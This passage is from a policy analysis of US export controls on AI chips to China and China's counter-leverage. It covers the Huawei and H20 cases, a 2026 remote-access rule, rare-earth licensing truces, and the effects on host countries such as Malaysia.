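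Beijing has been more relaxed about other channels. It let Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot rent American chips abroad on a large scale and left tens of thousands of relays running. It may value American compute highly as long as the chips do not compete with Huawei's at home. In that case, rented compute is a better bargaining tool than chip sales. A data center can also suspend a customer's access and later restore it, while chips already sold to China would keep working after a new dispute.

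Washington has cut off supplies several times at great cost to American companies, but it has also reversed itself, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with China's conduct, such as lobbying or a share of the revenue. Beijing could conclude that waiting works better than conceding. A deal could reduce this problem by proceeding in small steps, with the United States releasing a fixed number of licenses each time inspectors confirm that China has done its part. Case-by-case licensing makes this possible in principle.

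### ZTE and Huawei

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred ZTE, a Chinese telecom company, from buying American parts for seven years. ZTE had admitted selling American equipment to Iran, and Commerce imposed the ban because the company had lied about punishing the staff involved. Within weeks ZTE halted its main operations. President Trump then announced that he was working with President Xi to save the company. Commerce lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by the United States.

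The United States had clear leverage over ZTE because the company could not replace the parts and could get its supplies back by meeting a specific demand. The pressure succeeded, but Farrell and Newman write that the case appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

Huawei was larger and better prepared. On 16 May 2019 BIS put it and 68 affiliates on its blacklist, but within days allowed some business to continue under a temporary license, which it renewed until August 2020. In the meantime Huawei stockpiled components. It also kept designing its own chips and having TSMC make them in Taiwan, which the original measure did not cover. Its revenue rose 19 percent in 2019.

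BIS closed the gap in May and August 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad for Huawei. TSMC, which had earned over a tenth of its revenue from Huawei, stopped deliveries that September. Without advanced chips, Huawei's phone business collapsed. Its total revenue fell 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold its budget phone brand, Honor.

The measures worked as denial for about three years, until Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC in August 2023. Huawei's revenue in 2024 was back near its 2020 peak. The measures achieved little as a bargaining tool. Trump suggested in 2019 that Huawei could be part of a trade deal, but the agreement the two countries signed in January 2020 left it out, and Washington never publicly said what the company would have to do to get off the list. In the terms used above, q was close to 100 percent.

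The case also shows how a cutoff can encourage companies to become less dependent. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, before it was blacklisted, so the US restrictions did not prompt their development. But the restrictions gave Huawei a strong reason to help SMIC improve, and gave other Chinese companies a reason to want a supplier that Washington could not cut off.

Chinese AI developers are in some ways easier targets than Huawei was. Moonshot, for example, does not design chips and cannot stockpile rented compute. However, it can buy chips from Huawei, while Huawei had no similar domestic supplier in 2020.

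### The H20 reversals

Washington stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, apparently to deny it the chips. By July, officials were defending the restart of sales both as a way to keep China supplied and as a bargain. In addition to his remark about addiction, Lutnick described the restart as part of an agreement on Chinese rare-earth magnets.

Each explanation weakened the others. If the H20 was dangerous enough to ban, allowing its sale in exchange for magnets was a bad trade. If Chinese developers' dependence on it served American interests, Washington had nothing to gain by stopping sales, and its threat to stop them again was not very believable. The stop also showed Chinese buyers that Washington could cut off their supply of American chips with a single letter, which gave them a strong reason to write software for Huawei's chips.

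Announcing the strategy did further damage. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that senior Chinese officials found Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting, and that regulators responded by discouraging companies from buying the H20. Keeping a customer dependent works best if the customer does not know that this is the aim. The reversals might have done no lasting harm if China had lacked an alternative, but its government had one that it wanted to promote.

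The episode looks more successful as a bargain, since China resumed magnet exports to American manufacturers. Access to the H20 may have helped settle that dispute, but how much is unclear because the two governments were trading several other concessions at the same time. Even if it did help, Washington used access to AI chips to regain a supply of magnets it had recently lost, and obtained no concessions on AI.

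### The rule of November 2026

The rule on remote access continued the shift back to denying China access to American chips. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* contrasts the White House of early 2025, which promised to undo Biden's chip controls, with the small group of officials who later drafted new ones. BIS says the rule aims to "undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips, and this stated aim includes no demand for Beijing to meet.

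The rule nevertheless leaves some room to bargain. Data centers that already served large Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a license, so a large part of the cutoff has not yet taken effect. Washington could make those licenses conditional on an agreement with Beijing, or grant them in stages. Once BIS has refused them, it can offer only to restore the access it took away, and that offer loses value as the developers find other chips.

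Restoring access may also take longer than ending it. BIS can decide to issue a license, but some of the computing capacity it would cover could already be committed to other customers. Data centers in Johor are already looking for American customers, and some may sign contracts for several years. Sellers that have learned to avoid Chinese business may not return to it after one policy change.

If Congress writes tighter chip limits into the annual defense bill, the president could not drop them at will, which would make a threat to keep them more believable and a promise to lift them less believable. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January, so Beijing also has to guess whether a deal with Trump would survive the new majority.

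The rule is hardest to reconcile with continued supply. The administration is willing to license H200s for the Chinese mainland, yet it now restricts Chinese companies' use of the same chips in Malaysia. The limit on rentals counts H100s as well as GB300s, and Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by the time the rule came out. Both facts weaken any defense of the combination as a policy of selling older chips and withholding only the newest. A Chinese developer planning its 2028 models would be unwise to assume that it can buy or rent American chips, so it has more reason to prepare its software for Chinese ones.

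## What China and third countries can do in return

The argument that the United States has leverage also assumes that Washington can accept the consequences of applying pressure. These include lost sales for American companies, any Chinese retaliation, and friction with countries such as Malaysia that host the data centers.

### How mutual dependence restrains both sides

A country under pressure has counter-leverage if it can change its opponent's conduct by harming the opponent in return, or threatening to. China's counter-leverage comes mainly from rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside car parts, drones and missiles.

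In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished two kinds of harm from a cutoff. Sensitivity is the harm a country suffers before it can adjust, and vulnerability is the harm that remains afterward. Dependence, as the term is used here for Chinese developers, means vulnerability. But governments often react to sensitivity, because a closed factory makes the news immediately.

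Let G be the benefit Washington expects from a cutoff, K the cost of lost American sales, R the cost of Chinese retaliation and r the chance of it. A cutoff makes sense for Washington when

G > K + r × R

Suppose American officials value slowing Chinese AI at $40 billion, lost sales would cost $10 billion, and a rare-earth embargo would cost American industry $100 billion. They should go ahead with a cutoff only if they put the chance of an embargo below 30 percent. Beijing can therefore deter a cutoff even if they aren't certain it would retaliate. China would also lose customers during an embargo and encourage them to find other suppliers, so Beijing has to make a similar calculation.

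A government that has fully carried out its threat has nothing left to withhold, so both governments have a reason to suspend their controls for short periods and keep them ready for use.

### Rare earths and the 50 percent rule

China does 70 percent of the world's rare-earth mining, 90 percent of the processing and 93 percent of the magnet manufacturing, according to *Divide and Rule* (Evenett, 2026), a study of Chinese export data. On 4 April 2025, in response to President Trump's tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and related magnets.

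By June, Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of the applications, according to *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Ford stopped making its Explorer in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki suspended production of the Swift. American imports of Chinese magnets fell to 46 tonnes in May, according to the data company S&P Global. That was roughly 7 percent of the 620 or so tonnes that Chinese customs recorded in July, when shipments were almost back to their 2024 average.

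Evenett notes that some manufacturers held only about a week's stock of magnets. A Chinese lab that can't buy new AI chips can still use its old ones, and the main harm is that its next model comes out later. Car companies were therefore likely to demand a deal long before Chinese AI developers did.

Washington first tried to retaliate. On 28 May it told American makers of chip-design software to stop selling to China and announced that it would revoke Chinese students' visas. Two weeks later, in London, the two governments agreed on a framework under which China would supply rare earths and magnets, and the students could stay. Washington lifted the software restrictions in early July.

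The next clash began in late September 2025, when BIS extended the license requirements for blacklisted companies to any subsidiary in which they own at least half. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* reports that Commerce wanted to close a loophole, while critics warned that American companies would have to spend a lot of time tracing their customers' owners. Applied Materials, which sells chipmaking equipment, expected the rule to cost it $600 million in sales over the following year.

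On 9 October China announced a much wider rare-earth rule. Foreign companies would need Chinese approval to export magnets if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the magnets' value, or if the magnets were made with Chinese technology. The rule resembled the American foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control chips made in Taiwan. Beijing planned to refuse most licenses for military users and to judge semiconductor cases individually. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff.

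Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce near Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its new rule for a year, and the United States did the same with the 50 percent rule. This is the clearest case of Chinese pressure stopping a US export control, although Washington kept its limits on Nvidia's best chips.

The White House said China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its rare-earth controls, but *China’s grip on rare earths remains tight amid Xi-Trump showdown* reported in May 2026 that the April 2025 licensing system was still in place. FDD (2025) had pointed out the same discrepancy soon after the truce.

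Evenett compared Chinese exports in the six months after Busan with those in the same months of the previous four years. China shipped about a quarter more magnets to the world than its average for those months, but 9 percent fewer to the United States. It sent the United States no yttrium metal. Evenett suggests that this may be delayed punishment for the trade war. However, the data leaves out rare-earth oxides, and China normally ships some of the metals to the United States in such small amounts that one large order could change the result. American buyers may also have wanted less.

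In November 2026 China and the United States extended their suspensions of certain export controls by about two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) report the Chinese decisions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) contains the American decision.

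| Measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licensing of seven rare earths and magnets | April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to 16 US entities | April 2025 | Suspended until about 10 January 2027 |
| US 50 percent rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
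| Chinese rule on foreign-made magnets | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US rule on remote access | November 2026 | In force |

### Refusing to buy

Some American officials wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent by selling them Nvidia's weaker chips. Beijing can defeat that strategy by telling Chinese companies not to buy the chips.

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the return of its H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors". The *Financial Times* reported that in September the regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China. In November, Reuters reported that state-funded data centers had to use Chinese AI chips, and that any site less than 30 percent complete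 had to remove foreign ones.

Without official pressure, a Chinese developer would usually buy from Nvidia and let its competitors find the faults in Huawei's chips. If every developer did this, Huawei would have few demanding customers and its software would improve slowly. The pressure gives Huawei those customers, but leaves the developers to deal with the faults.

Beijing's purchasing policy could deprive Chinese developers of considerable computing power. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong have more computing power than all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei planned to make in 2026. Until November, developers could make up for some of this loss by renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia, without taking sales from Huawei in China. The US rule on remote access makes the loss harder to offset. It also makes the chips in Hong Kong more useful as a reserve, because Beijing can let them into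 the mainland at any time and Washington has no easy way to take them back.

Supplying Nvidia chips to keep China dependent on them fails as a strategy if the Chinese government can easily stop companies from buying them. This is so even if, as supporters of continued supply could argue, perhaps correctly, Beijing's resistance shows how much it fears that dependence.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

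China also proposed to limit exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October 2026 two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control catalog, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of them and restrict exports of the other 26. The prohibited exports include the core technology of large models trained on key national data, and of AI agents that serve national defense or core government work.

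According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, China would restrict a large model's core technology if the model meets any of several criteria. These include using at least 10²⁶ operations in training, having at least 2 trillion parameters, and ranking among the world's ten best models. The training threshold matches the one in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

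The exemptions are broad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, and the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). 荣 says the published versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt, even though both models have more than 2 trillion parameters. The controls would apply to ERNIE 5.0, which is a closed model.

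This gives Beijing little leverage in return, because the exemptions cover the main ways Americans use Chinese models. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about going further by restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. That would deprive American companies of some cheap models, but Chinese developers would lose foreign customers, and Americans could keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

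The draft would do more to stop Chinese technology from leaving the country through company sales. Manus, a start-up known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus said in August that it was independent again. The new controls would cover changes of ownership like the planned sale to Meta.

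They could also complicate training abroad. 荣 says the draft restricts substantial overseas deployment of unpublished models that meet the tests, and the commerce ministry has promised simpler licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centers overseas. A developer that rents machines in Johor to train a closed flagship model might therefore need a Chinese license, while the neocloud that supplies them needs an American one.

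The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The public comment period closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the draft came out.

### The Shenzhen summit

BIS published its rule on remote access three days before Trump met Xi at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry asked the United States to resume consultations and threatened countermeasures if it did not, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*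 (2026).

The leaders met for an hour on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and announced nothing about chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved. Trump said they had talked about AI. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China's official account mentioned neither chip controls nor the Nvidia scandal. The leaders may have discussed chips in private.

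Their meetings in May and September had produced more, including better communication about AI risks, a framework for $30 billion of tariff reductions and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. They expected to meet again in Miami in December.

On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, Beijing extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026). BIS had blacklisted Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex the day before. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire.

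China may be keeping that option for the negotiations over the truce. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step". Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group counted an easing of the American technology embargo among China's gains from the summits. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that tightened the embargo on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

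The timing of the remote access rule also suggests that Chinese counter-leverage is not preventing new chip controls. On 6 November Zhou relayed an argument that the Commerce Department had been unusually quiet because Washington feared another clash like the one over the 50 percent rule. The department issued the remote access rule ten days later.

### The host countries

Data center and cloud investment in Malaysia totaled 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026. About a third of large sites in the region have Chinese owners or customers. If a similar share of Malaysia's investment depended on Chinese customers, about 41 billion ringgit ($10 billion) was at risk. The Malaysian economy would lose much less than that, because most of the money spent on an AI data center goes to imported machines, and other customers may take over the space.

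Singapore has less land for data centers, but Nvidia billed customers there for 18 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2025. It shipped less than 2 percent of its sales to the country. Singapore's government says it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes false declarations. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

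Since July 2025, Malaysia has required exporters to give 30 days' notice before sending high-performance American AI chips out of the country. After the Megaspeed affair, its trade ministry said Malaysia "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", Tang reports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and a worse status. It may also blacklist foreign companies involved or temporarily ban exports to them. Malaysia does around 13 percent of the world's chip packaging and testing, so import restrictions worry it more than losing some data center tenants would.

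China is Malaysia's largest trading partner and has accused Washington of interfering in its normal trade with other countries. A host government that helps enforce the US rule too eagerly could face pressure from Beijing.

Host countries have some bargaining power. Malaysia has one of the largest rare-earth processing plants outside China, run by the Australian company Lynas, and Brazil has the world's second-largest rare-earth reserves. Washington needs both if it is to depend less on China. Host countries could also turn to Huawei, though this is risky. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break US export rules. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 of these chips, and the government withdrew the statement within a day or so.

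### What the controls cost American companies

Nvidia got $17 billion, or 13 percent of its revenue, from China in the year to January 2025. After the US government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of sales in a single quarter. In late 2026, losing Chinese customers probably cost Nvidia much less. The company said demand far exceeded supply, so it could sell a chip meant for Alibaba to somebody else. Lost sales will matter more if supply catches up with demand.

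Other suppliers have fewer alternative customers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines American companies whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. The suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in stock market value compared with how their shares would otherwise have been expected to move. Their profitability and employment also fell, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with American or allied ones. It doesn't estimate the value of any security benefit.

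American data centers also depend on Chinese parts. Optical transceivers turn electrical signals into light and back, and AI data centers use them to connect large numbers of chips. Chinese companies supply nearly two thirds of the world's transceivers, according to the research firm Counterpoint (cited in *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*, Stanciuc, 2026). In August 2026 the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models, over fears of data theft and malware. Counterpoint warned that cutting off Chinese suppliers would raise costs for companies such as Amazon and Microsoft and leave their AI chips idle more often.

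Suppose a shortage of transceivers kept data from reaching 2 percent of the chips in a 100,000-chip data center. At $50,000 a chip, that would leave $100 million of hardware idle, far more than many of the missing parts cost. Beijing could threaten to cause such a shortage itself. But the threat would also hurt China, because foreign buyers provide most of the revenue of Zhongji Innolight, a leading maker. Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16 percent on news of the draft ban. Chinese transceiver companies also have factories in Thailand, which a Chinese export ban might not fully cover.

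### Do the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency?

When critics say the controls push China to build substitutes, supporters point out that Beijing was already trying to do so. Its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, set a goal of making 40 percent of core components and materials at home by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025.

China fell far short of those goals in chips. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, produced 16.7 percent of the chips sold there in 2021, up from 12.7 percent a decade earlier. Supporters of the controls are right that the ambition is old, but the slow progress supports the critics' case, because it suggests subsidies achieved little while Chinese companies could freely buy better foreign chips.

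Researchers use comparisons to estimate what China would have done without the controls. A close parallel is China's own decision to restrict rare-earth exports in 2010. Laura Alfaro and three colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found that innovation and exports then surged outside China in industries that rely heavily on rare earths. Foreign companies thus responded much as critics expect Chinese chipmakers to respond to American restrictions. But a cutoff can lead to many inventions without ending dependence. Fifteen years after the 2010 restrictions, China still made 93 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets and could stop production at a car plant in Chicago.

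Research on Chinese companies is also mixed. *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling*, by Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei, uses patents to measure how far Chinese and American technology had grown apart in each field. Greater separation was associated with more Chinese patents but lower productivity and valuations among Chinese companies. This is a correlation, and the data predates the 2022 chip controls.

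The effect also depends on what Washington restricts. Blocking Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while blocking lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. Both kinds of control are in force, so the supply of Chinese chips may not grow faster even if demand does. Allowing Nvidia's sales again might not reverse the trend, because Beijing has already shown that it will restrict purchases to protect Chinese chipmakers. It might have been less determined to do so if Washington had never cut off supplies.

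Even if the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, they may still serve Washington's aims. Suppose China would stop needing American AI chips in 2036 without controls and in 2032 with them. The controls would then hold back Chinese developers until 2032, but Washington would lose four years in which it could have threatened a cutoff. Someone who expects the most important advances in AI before 2032 would probably accept that loss, while someone who expects a much longer contest has more reason to favor selling the chips.
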